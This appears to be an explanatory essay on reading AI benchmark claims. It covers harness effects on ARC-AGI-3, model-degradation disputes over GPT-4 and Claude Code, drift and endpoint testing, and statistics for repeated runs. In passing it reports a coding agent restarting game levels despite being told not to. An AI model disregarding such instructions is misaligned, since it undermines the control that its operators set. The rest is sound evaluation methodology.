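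These results support OpenAI's explanation from July, though with a newer model. This time the benchmark's makers ran the test, on games that OpenAI had not published or chosen.

The effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. Going from low to max added 45 percentage points with the Standard harness and less than one with the adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra also did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps, with private reasoning switched off, the model reasoned in its visible reply, which that harness preserves. Someone could check this guess against the game replays the foundation publishes.

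With the adapter, each step up in effort made the run cheaper, so effort is a poor guide to spending and a report needs to give both. Over 55 games, the best Standard run cost about $475 per game and the best adapter run about $342. The foundation had paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* caps each run at $10,000, but every run in the table cost more, so a reader who relied on the policy would badly underestimate the budget.

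Under the policy, the foundation also uses a single run rather than an average, so the 1.3-point gap between high and max with the adapter may well be luck. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure, 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that an earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6%, the score at max effort. OpenAI may simply have switched to the highest score in the table. The switch made little difference here, but quoting the best of six settings biases the reported score upward.

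News articles then made a worse mistake, including TNW's own, as TNW acknowledged. They compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter, the first perfect score on the benchmark. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gave only the 100%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gave both figures and reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter. Fable therefore leads Astra by about 11 points on the Standard harness but apparently trails by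 about two with an adapter, so any claim about which model plays these games better needs to specify the harness.

### Near-perfect scores from outside teams

Other teams had meanwhile reported near-perfect scores from Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for AI agents, reports a score of 99.95% with every level completed. The harness saved each grid to a file and kept a log of the whole game. Opus 5 could search the log, write and run scripts, and put its next moves in another file for the harness to carry out.

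The team attributed the whole jump from 30.16% to the harness, but the set of games had changed as well. Its agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", which is the number of public games. *Schema* (2026) describes another agent that was also tested on the 25 public games, and explains that the semi-private and private games are not available for general academic use. Strands Agents also mentions that the chip maker NVIDIA scored 100% using Opus 5 with NVIDIA's own harness, but doesn't say which games NVIDIA used. They were probably the public ones, since outsiders can't normally run the others.

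The public games had been online since March, so their solutions could have been in Opus 5's training data, and anyone building a harness could have studied them. Nothing suggests that the Strands agent was replaying memorized moves. Its scripts and logs look like those of a system solving the games as it went. But a score on public games can't rule out memorization, and it shouldn't be listed alongside an official score.

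A second problem with the team's account is that its description of the harness as the same minimal software developers use every day seems true only of the part that runs the agent. The surrounding part converts ARC-AGI-3 grids to text, requires moves in the benchmark's own format, and draws on PRO-LONG, a research harness that the foundation had used in early testing of the games. Under Chollet's rule, the harness probably counts as one that contains knowledge of the benchmark.

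Later results make the outside scores more believable and weaken the foundation's original argument against engineered harnesses. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%. The competition uses the private games, so a purpose-built system can do well on games its builders have never seen. The foundation's deeper concern remains, because this result doesn't show that the system would be any good at something other than ARC-AGI-3.

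### A common harness or a native one

There is good reason to compare models using a common harness. If each company uses its own, a difference in scores may come from the model or from the software built around it. The foundation also wants to know how a model handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for, as its human testers had to do with an unfamiliar game. It believes that a future AI with human-level general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness.

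The same test conditions can affect models differently. When a harness deletes a model's earlier reasoning, a model trained with that reasoning in view loses more than one that habitually writes everything down. According to Faisal's figures, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter, a far bigger gap than Fable's. So the Standard harness seems partly to measure how well a model takes notes. Note-taking may be a real part of intelligence, but a low score doesn't show that the model can't work out the games. Poor note-taking may hide that ability, as poor motor control can hide babies' abilities.

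OpenAI argues for using a native harness, meaning one that uses the features the developer designed for the model, because it matches what customers use. A buyer deciding whether to build on Astra will have retained reasoning and compaction available, and gains little from knowing how Astra performs without them. But OpenAI is recommending the test settings for a model it sells. A native harness also doesn't show everything that users get. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, partly because the model was bad at working out what people wanted, an ability that a game with fixed rules and a definite goal hardly tests.

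The foundation publishes both scores, labelled by harness, because they measure different things. The Standard score shows how models compare through the same simple interface, and the adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Publishing both seems logically right to me, and it leaves each side fewer ways to explain away a result.

The adapter result is enough to support a booster's claim that Astra can solve these games, and a skeptic can't rebut that claim by quoting the 62.7%. Claiming that Astra is better at them than Sol requires using the same harness for both.

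The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. The foundation attributes such results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers could not run code.

Measuring how much each part contributes requires varying one part at a time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests four versions of an agent on the public games, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two reasoning effort settings each, and reports token use as well as scores. Its method section notes that the agent sometimes restarted levels on its own despite being told not to, so a harness's written instructions don't guarantee what the system will do.

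None of this settles how far the ability extends beyond the games. Gary Marcus, the skeptic from the image bet, accepted that Astra was impressive, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question was how robust its ability to model new environments would be. The foundation declined to call Astra a human-level general intelligence.

### What to write down

An earlier dispute lasted longer because outsiders had less information. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. Some readers concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released model was also not the one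 from December. ARC Prize, which tested the o3 preview on its own puzzles, had instructions to use an extra sampling setting on top of reasoning effort. Both FrontierMath scores may have been accurate for the systems that produced them, but OpenAI's announcement didn't describe its system fully enough for anyone to explain the 15-point difference.

A good description can be short. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) fits most of one into its abstract. The system ran the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit limited hardware, in Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. It had no internet access, kept its notes and scripts in files, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with one graphics processor and nine hours.

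A system description should contain:

- the exact model version and the date of the test
- the route to the model, such as an app or a particular programming interface
- the harness, preferably as published code, with its standing instructions and the prompt
- what the model keeps between steps, and what happens when the conversation gets too long
- the reasoning effort and any sampling settings, including how many answers the system produced before choosing one
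- the tools, and whether the model could run code or reach the internet
- the limits on attempts, actions, time and hardware, along with what the run actually cost
- any training or engineering aimed at this kind of test, and whether the people who did it had seen the test items
- who ran the test, on which set of tasks, and whether the published score is the only one or the best of several

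## Checking whether the model has changed

Even a complete description of a system goes out of date if the company changes it without saying so. A few weeks after a release, users often disagree about whether the model "got worse" or is the same and the novelty has worn off. Either can be true, and memory is a poor way to decide, since nobody remembers exactly how good last month's answers were.

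### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) appeared to confirm the suspicion about GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared snapshots from March and June 2023. Snapshots are fixed, dated versions of a model that customers can call by name. They asked each snapshot to think step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

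All 500 numbers were prime, so the score only measured how often the model answered "yes". A program that always prints "yes" would score 100% and one that always prints "no" would score 0%, though neither can identify primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out this flaw in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the snapshots on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version said almost all of them were prime, and the June version said almost all of them were not. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that the only change was in which answer they guessed.

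Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. The table compares their revised results with those of two rules that anyone could follow without a model.

| | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answer "composite" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |

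The last-digit rule may explain why the March version did well on one set of composites and badly on the other. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. The match with the March scores doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the rule, but its replies also fit that explanation. For 19997, it listed all the primes it needed to try and then said, without showing any division, that none divided the number.

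The June version did do worse, though by much less than the original figures suggested. It is less clear that it had lost an ability. Its replies averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638 in March, because it didn't follow the instruction to think step by step and usually just answered "[No]". The March version scored only 59.6% without that instruction, so most of its advantage came from writing out the steps. The test therefore shows little about how well the June version could have done if it had written them out too.

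Narayanan and Kapoor base their version of the distinction between competence and performance on how models are trained. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in its long initial training, while companies often adjust its behavior through cheaper training afterwards. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the capability. The division between initial and later training is less neat now that developers also use later training to teach models to reason.

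Another apparent decline in GPT-4 turned out to be an improvement. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10% in the June version. That version had put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic judge could not run code with the marks in it. When Chen and colleagues removed them, 70% of the June version's answers passed. The marks could still have broken software that fed GPT-4's output straight into another program, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a lost ability.

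Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice to measure run-to-run variation, a check that others should copy. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. Between two runs of the same version, only 2.8% differed for March and 7.0% for June, so run-to-run variation could not explain the change.

Simon Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought people were noticing more of its flaws. He added that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". In a similar argument over a product three years later, the users turned out to be right.

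### The Claude Code dispute

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which a Claude model reads and edits files and runs commands. In March 2026 users began to complain that it had become careless. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* describes two rival theories. One was that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, or "nerfed", Claude to save computing power. The other was that users had got used to something that once seemed magical.

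In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 session files. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik did the data analysis. His own version, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), says that Claude wrote it from his logs from January 30 to April 1. Claude read 6.6 files per edit early in that period and 2.0 by mid-March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Its private reasoning also seemed to have shrunk by two thirds by late February.

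These statistics are far better than anecdotes, but Vanik's work had changed too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, with 80 times as many requests to the model. The number of reads per edit was also unstable, falling from 21.8 in the first few days to 6.3 the following week, all within the period that the analysis counts as good. A filter for phrases such as "good stopping point" flagged Claude 173 times after March 8 and never before, but this count was biased because Vanik had compiled the phrases from incidents in the bad period.

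Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. Anthropic had recently stopped showing users the model's reasoning, which he said changed only the display. An AI reading the logs might have counted hidden reasoning as missing. He acknowledged two real changes. Since February 9, the newest model, Opus 4.6, had set the length of its own reasoning, and in early March the default reasoning effort had dropped from high to medium, with a notice on screen. Users could raise the setting to get more reasoning.

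This was the "wrong settings" reply, and users could check it by setting effort to the maximum. One commenter said he had had no terrible sessions since doing so. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quoted Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had also used the maximum setting and still found Claude "extremely sloppy".

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

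| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results in Anthropic's tests, with much shorter waits |
| A bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, deleted older reasoning on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | Claude forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself |
| An instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

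The reasoning bug resembles the fault that OpenAI later found in the ARC-AGI-3 harness. Raising the effort setting would not have fixed it, which may explain Papailiopoulos's experience.

Anthropic's own tests had missed these problems. Many of its staff used a different build of Claude Code, an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions, and its pre-release evaluations of the word limit showed no decline. Because the changes reached users at different times, the complaints also looked much like the usual mix of feedback.

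Claude Code had got worse, as its users said, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, the company had not substituted a weaker model. Willison (2026) also concluded that the problems were real but that the models were not to blame. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software sends requests directly to a model. A careful skeptic could therefore have tested Opus 4.6 through the API, found nothing wrong, and used this good evidence about a different system to tell Claude Code's users that they were imagining the decline.

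The three changes do not explain everything in the AMD analysis, because the apparent drop in reasoning in late February came before all of them. Letting the model choose how long to reason is an obvious possible cause, but Anthropic did not list that among its mistakes. The AMD logs ended on April 1, so the word limit cannot have contributed and the reasoning bug can have affected only their last week, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the AMD symptoms closely matched the three causes.

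The company's motive is also hard to establish from outside. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported continuing speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic said that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that it never deliberately degrades its models. Less reasoning saves both users' time and the company's computing power, so either motive could explain the changes.

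An API can also start giving worse answers when nobody has changed the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem about infrastructure bugs that had degraded Claude's answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

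### LiveNerf, a test that either side could lose

These disputes are hard to settle mainly because people start measuring after they become suspicious, when it is too late to record how the system behaved before. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, an attempt to start earlier. The project began on September 24, 2026, two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

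NinjaHawk first tested Opus 5.5 on 2,336 questions from science, mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, asking each one four times. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. NinjaHawk chose 78 that the model sometimes got right and asked them every day through a fixed version of Claude Code, with the same prompts, settings and grading. The first ten days served as the baseline. NinjaHawk decided in advance to count a later ten-day period as different only if the change passed a 99% significance threshold.

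A simple model from educational testing shows why borderline questions are more sensitive. Suppose a system of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*)). If its ability changes by a small amount Δθ, then *p* changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)Δθ. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a question the system gets right half the time, but only about 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time. A decline that lowers the score on the borderline question by five points lowers the score on the easy one by about 0.2 points. Results on borderline questions also vary more by chance, but only about five times as much, while the effect is 25 times as large, so detecting the same decline with easy questions would take about 25 times as many runs.

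The drawback is that some questions are borderline because they are badly written. When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 of the questions, eight seemed to have the wrong official answer and about 30 were ambiguous. A better model could lose points on a question whose official answer is wrong. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged and analyzed the effect of the faulty questions separately. This was the right choice because dropping questions after seeing the scores would have let it choose the result.

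Opus 5.5 scored 58.4% in the baseline period, then 59.2% and 57.1%. The table also includes trials in which NinjaHawk deliberately changed the system to test whether the panel would detect the change. The figures after ± are standard errors, which measure the typical size of the chance error in each difference.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Days 11–20 against baseline | +0.7 ± 1.8 | +3% |
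| Days 21–30 against baseline | −1.5 ± 1.8 | +1% |
| Medium effort against high | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Low effort against high | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Opus 5 in place of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | about −23% |

Neither ten-day period passed the threshold, but a real decline could have gone undetected. An ordinary 95% test flags a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors. A real change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for the test to catch it 80% of the time. The total is 2.8 standard errors of 1.8 points each, or about 5 points. With the stricter 99% threshold, the change has to be about 6.2 points, and NinjaHawk's own estimate is 6.6. A true fall of 3 points would have passed the 99% threshold less than one time in five. LiveNerf is therefore good evidence against a large, lasting decline on these questions but weak evidence against a small one. Because the panel magnifies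 changes, though, a 5-point fall on it would probably correspond to a much smaller fall on an ordinary benchmark.

The token counts are more informative about reasoning effort than the accuracy scores. Lowering effort from high to medium, as Anthropic had done in March, did not clearly change accuracy but cut the output by a quarter. In the daily runs, the median output stayed within about 3% of the baseline. A booster rebutting the claim that Anthropic secretly reduced Opus 5.5's effort should cite that figure rather than the accuracy scores.

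LiveNerf would probably have missed the spring's problems in Claude Code, because a fixed version of Claude Code would not have received the new word limit and a short exam question doesn't leave a session idle for an hour. Running a second set of tests each day on the latest version, including some long coding sessions, would help to locate a fault. If both sets of scores fell, the likely cause would be the model or the servers, whereas a fall in only the latest version's scores would suggest a fault in the harness.

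### Snapshots and their retirement

Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June snapshots because OpenAI was still serving both. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months. Once a company retires a snapshot, outsiders can't rerun a disputed test on it, so they can't check the reply "that was the old model". Someone who expects a dispute should run the old and new snapshots side by side while both are available, and save the full answers as well as the scores. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep the weights.

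Requesting a snapshot by name also does not guarantee getting that model. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It recorded the change in its public changelog, but a researcher who missed the entry and kept using the old name would have been testing the new model without knowing it.

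Providers can also change how they run a model, for example by quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely to save memory). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that users of a supposedly fixed version have had no practical way to check that it stays the same.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address to which software sends requests for a particular model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats what an endpoint serves as a statistical question of whether its answers come from the same distribution as a set of reference answers. The reference answers can come from published weights or, for a closed model, from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

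The tester sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to both sources and collects about ten answers per prompt from each, at the same temperature. For any two answers to one prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test statistic is

*D* = (average *k* within the reference answers) + (average *k* within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average *k* between the two sets).

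If both sources run the same model, an answer from one should resemble answers from the other as much as it resembles other answers from its own source, so *D* should be near zero. The tester can estimate how large *D* could be by chance by pooling the answers, splitting them randomly into two groups, recalculating *D*, and repeating this many times. The endpoint fails the test if its real *D* is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

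In simulations with altered models, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues also tried it on 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. At the 1% false-alarm rate they had set, chance alone would produce less than one failure on average. One of them, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this, and the method and data are public.

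An endpoint that fails the test is not necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, differences in the distribution of answers explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing does not prove an endpoint is faithful either. The study tested resellers who claimed to offer official models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers distinguishable from the real model's.

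A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting another model for only some requests, or by recognizing test prompts and sending them to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers both tactics and counters the second with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Benchmark scores are a poor way to catch such substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a quantized model can score close to the original, and that a provider who doesn't disclose the temperature setting can blame a low score on it.

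Newer methods are cheap enough for constant monitoring. Le Merrer's group sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first tokens, and found 37 suspected changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint hourly this way costs about $0.14 a year, against $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities.

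Lalanne's group needed only the visible output. They looked for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, a model may alternate between the two, and a tiny change in its weights can break the tie so that it always picks the same one. These prompts are sensitive for much the same reason as LiveNerf's borderline questions. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change, including the Mistral model that Together AI had replaced.

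Such tests can detect changes too small for any user to notice, so a positive result is not evidence that the model has got worse. Testers can best use them to decide when to rerun a fixed set of questions, which can show whether the answers have declined.

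## Deciding how many runs a verdict needs

The same model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A booster can therefore dismiss any failure as bad luck, and a skeptic can dismiss any success as a fluke. To judge either claim, we need to estimate how often the model succeeds, and a single run gives very little information about that.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

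Most of the variation between runs is deliberate, because the software normally draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, so a single different draw can change the rest of the answer.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238,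 which it rounds to 1,240.

The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Each processor core can compute a whole sum when the batch is large, but in a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts. Other people's traffic can therefore alter the last digits of a user's probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs.

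The company sent an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a difference in wording doesn't necessarily make an answer better or worse. The effect can be more serious in models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different lines of reasoning and affect accuracy.

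Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the order of the additions the same for every batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version, which is about 62% longer than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers.

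Another such program, vLLM, now offers the fix as a setting. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it works even with the temperature above 0 if the user also fixes the seed, a number that determines the random draws. But *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) points out that answers can still change when an operator splits the model across a different number of processors. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that the fix slows every request, including those that don't need it. People who run open-weight models themselves can choose to accept the slowdown, but customers of a closed model depend on the company to offer something similar.

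A hundred identical answers from a deterministic server count as only one observation, and that answer may be one the model would seldom give at its usual temperature. To measure a success rate, a tester can use a different seed for each run and record the seeds, so that the runs vary but anyone with the same set-up can reproduce them.

### What one screenshot shows

A genuine screenshot of a correct answer shows that the model did the task once, and it can refute the claim that no such system can do it. How strongly it suggests that the model can do similar tasks depends on how hard the answer is to guess. A correct 12-digit product is strong evidence, while a correct "yes" is almost no evidence. The screenshot is very weak evidence that the model is reliable, just as a screenshot of one failure is very weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

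When *n* independent runs all fail, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* is the rate at which the chance of *n* failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equals 5%. At any higher rate, that many failures would be even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When every run succeeds, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs | If all fail, the success rate could still be as high as | If all succeed, it could still be as low as |
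|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

If every run fails, the upper bound on the success rate is close to 3/*n* for more than about ten runs. A tester can choose the lowest success rate that would matter and divide 3 by it to find how many runs are needed. A 1% success rate could be valuable in a search for proofs that a computer can check, so a skeptic would need about 300 straight failures to rule it out. If anything below 50% would be useless, five straight failures are enough.

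Showing that a system succeeds more than nine times in ten takes 29 straight successes, or 46 runs with one failure. But a test this short often fails good systems. A system with a true success rate of 95% would get 29 successes in a row only 23% of the time. If the test were 200 runs with up to 12 failures allowed, that system would pass about 80% of the time, while a system at exactly 90% would pass less than 5% of the time.

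These figures assume that the tester fixed the number of runs beforehand and reports them all. People who post screenshots seldom do either. If a system succeeds 5% of the time, someone who wants to show that it works has a 92% chance of getting at least one success in 50 tries. If it succeeds 90% of the time, a skeptic has a 65% chance of getting at least one failure in ten. Both can post real results, but readers who don't know the number of attempts can't tell which system they are looking at.

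Reruns can also reveal that an apparent success was a mistake. GDELT Project's *AGI & LLM Reasoning* describes asking a model about a still from a Russian news broadcast on the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines. The model connected the picture to a "Great Game", a long struggle between Russia and the West, and a researcher who saw this called it another of the "glimmers of AGI". On the second run, the model treated the phrase as the name of an organization with a website. On the third, it correctly identified the phrase as the title of the television show, which meant the first answer had been a misreading.

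GDELT recommends running each prompt three to five times and counting a success as a real capability only if it appears in most runs. A few reruns take little effort and can catch this sort of mistake, but the majority rule is too strict for a claim that a system *can* do something. A model that solves a hard, unguessable problem in one run out of five has some ability to solve it. For benchmarks, GDELT would fail a model on any question it got wrong even once in five runs. Under that rule, a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time would still fail it 41% of the time.

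### One success in *k* tries, or *k* in a row

GDELT's benchmark rule is an example of "all *k*" scoring, in which a system gets credit for a question only if all *k* attempts succeed. With "at least one of *k*" scoring, one success is enough. Researchers often write these as pass^*k* and pass@*k*. For a system with success rate *p* on independent attempts, the expected scores are

- at least one of *k*: 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
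- all *k*: *p*ᵏ

A system that succeeds half the time scores 99.9% over ten attempts if one success is enough, and 0.1% if every attempt must succeed. Boosters will naturally quote the first figure and skeptics the second, and both are correct. The gap widens with more attempts, until any system that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails scores close to 100% by the first rule and close to zero by the second.

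The better rule depends on what happens to wrong answers. If a computer can check each attempt, as it can with a formal proof, the user needs only one good attempt in ten, although they pay for all ten. If nobody checks, wrong answers reach the user, and an "at least one" score hides them. A score under either rule should appear with its *k* and the single-try success rate.

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested two GPT-4o models on difficult science questions, asking each question 100 times at temperature 0. The models scored highest when 51 correct answers out of 100 were enough to pass a question. When all 100 had to be correct, they scored barely better than random guessing in most conditions. That comparison is too harsh, because someone guessing among four options would essentially never get the same question right 100 times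 in a row. The models are also old, but the experiment shows that changing the pass mark alone can reverse a verdict on the same answers.

The two rules are most useful together, because they show whether a model fails the same questions every time or different ones on each run, which an average doesn't show. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every question. Both average 50% on a single try. With four attempts at each question, the first model still scores 50% by either rule, while the second scores 94% by "at least one" and 6% by "all four". More attempts would help only the second model. NinjaHawk's screening of Opus 5.5 looked much more like the first case.

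### Why repeats don't replace more questions

If most questions come out the same way every time, repeating them adds little information about how the model would do on other questions. If a test asks 20 questions 50 times each, and a model always gets the same ten right and the other ten wrong, it scores 50% on 1,000 answers. Treating these as 1,000 independent results gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. But the tester has learned how the model does on only 20 questions, and another 20 could easily have included 13 that the model gets right.

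The remedy is to cluster the standard error by question. The tester first works out the fraction of correct answers *s*ᵢ for each of the *m* questions, and then treats those fractions as the data. If *s̄* is their average,

standard error = √( Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² / (*m*(*m* − 1)) ).

In the example this gives 11.5 points, seven times the naive figure. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would have taken the same number of runs and reduced the error to about 1.6 points. A tester estimating an average score should therefore usually add questions rather than repeats, if more questions are available. Repeats are worth running when the claim concerns those particular questions, when new questions are expensive to write, or when the aim is to measure consistency.

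In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, starting the prompt with "Please" instead of "I order you" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by as much as 60 percentage points, but the differences balanced out across the whole set. A tester who had asked only one of those questions, 100 times each way, would have found a statistically significant effect and could have wrongly concluded that politeness helps in general, or that it hurts, depending on the question. This is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy again, with one question instead of one prompt taken to represent all the others.

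Questions can also come in groups, such as several about the same picture or several versions of one puzzle. A model that misunderstands the picture may get all of its questions wrong, so the tester should cluster the standard errors by group.

### Easy questions, every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, is meant to measure how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of a seed question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On the strict measure, a model succeeds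 on a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The models had no web search and could not run code.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the strict measure with 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

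Such a score is easy to misinterpret, as news coverage showed. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, wrote that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. One in thirteen is the failure rate for families, each of which requires 16 correct answers. Astra got only 2.2% of individual answers wrong.

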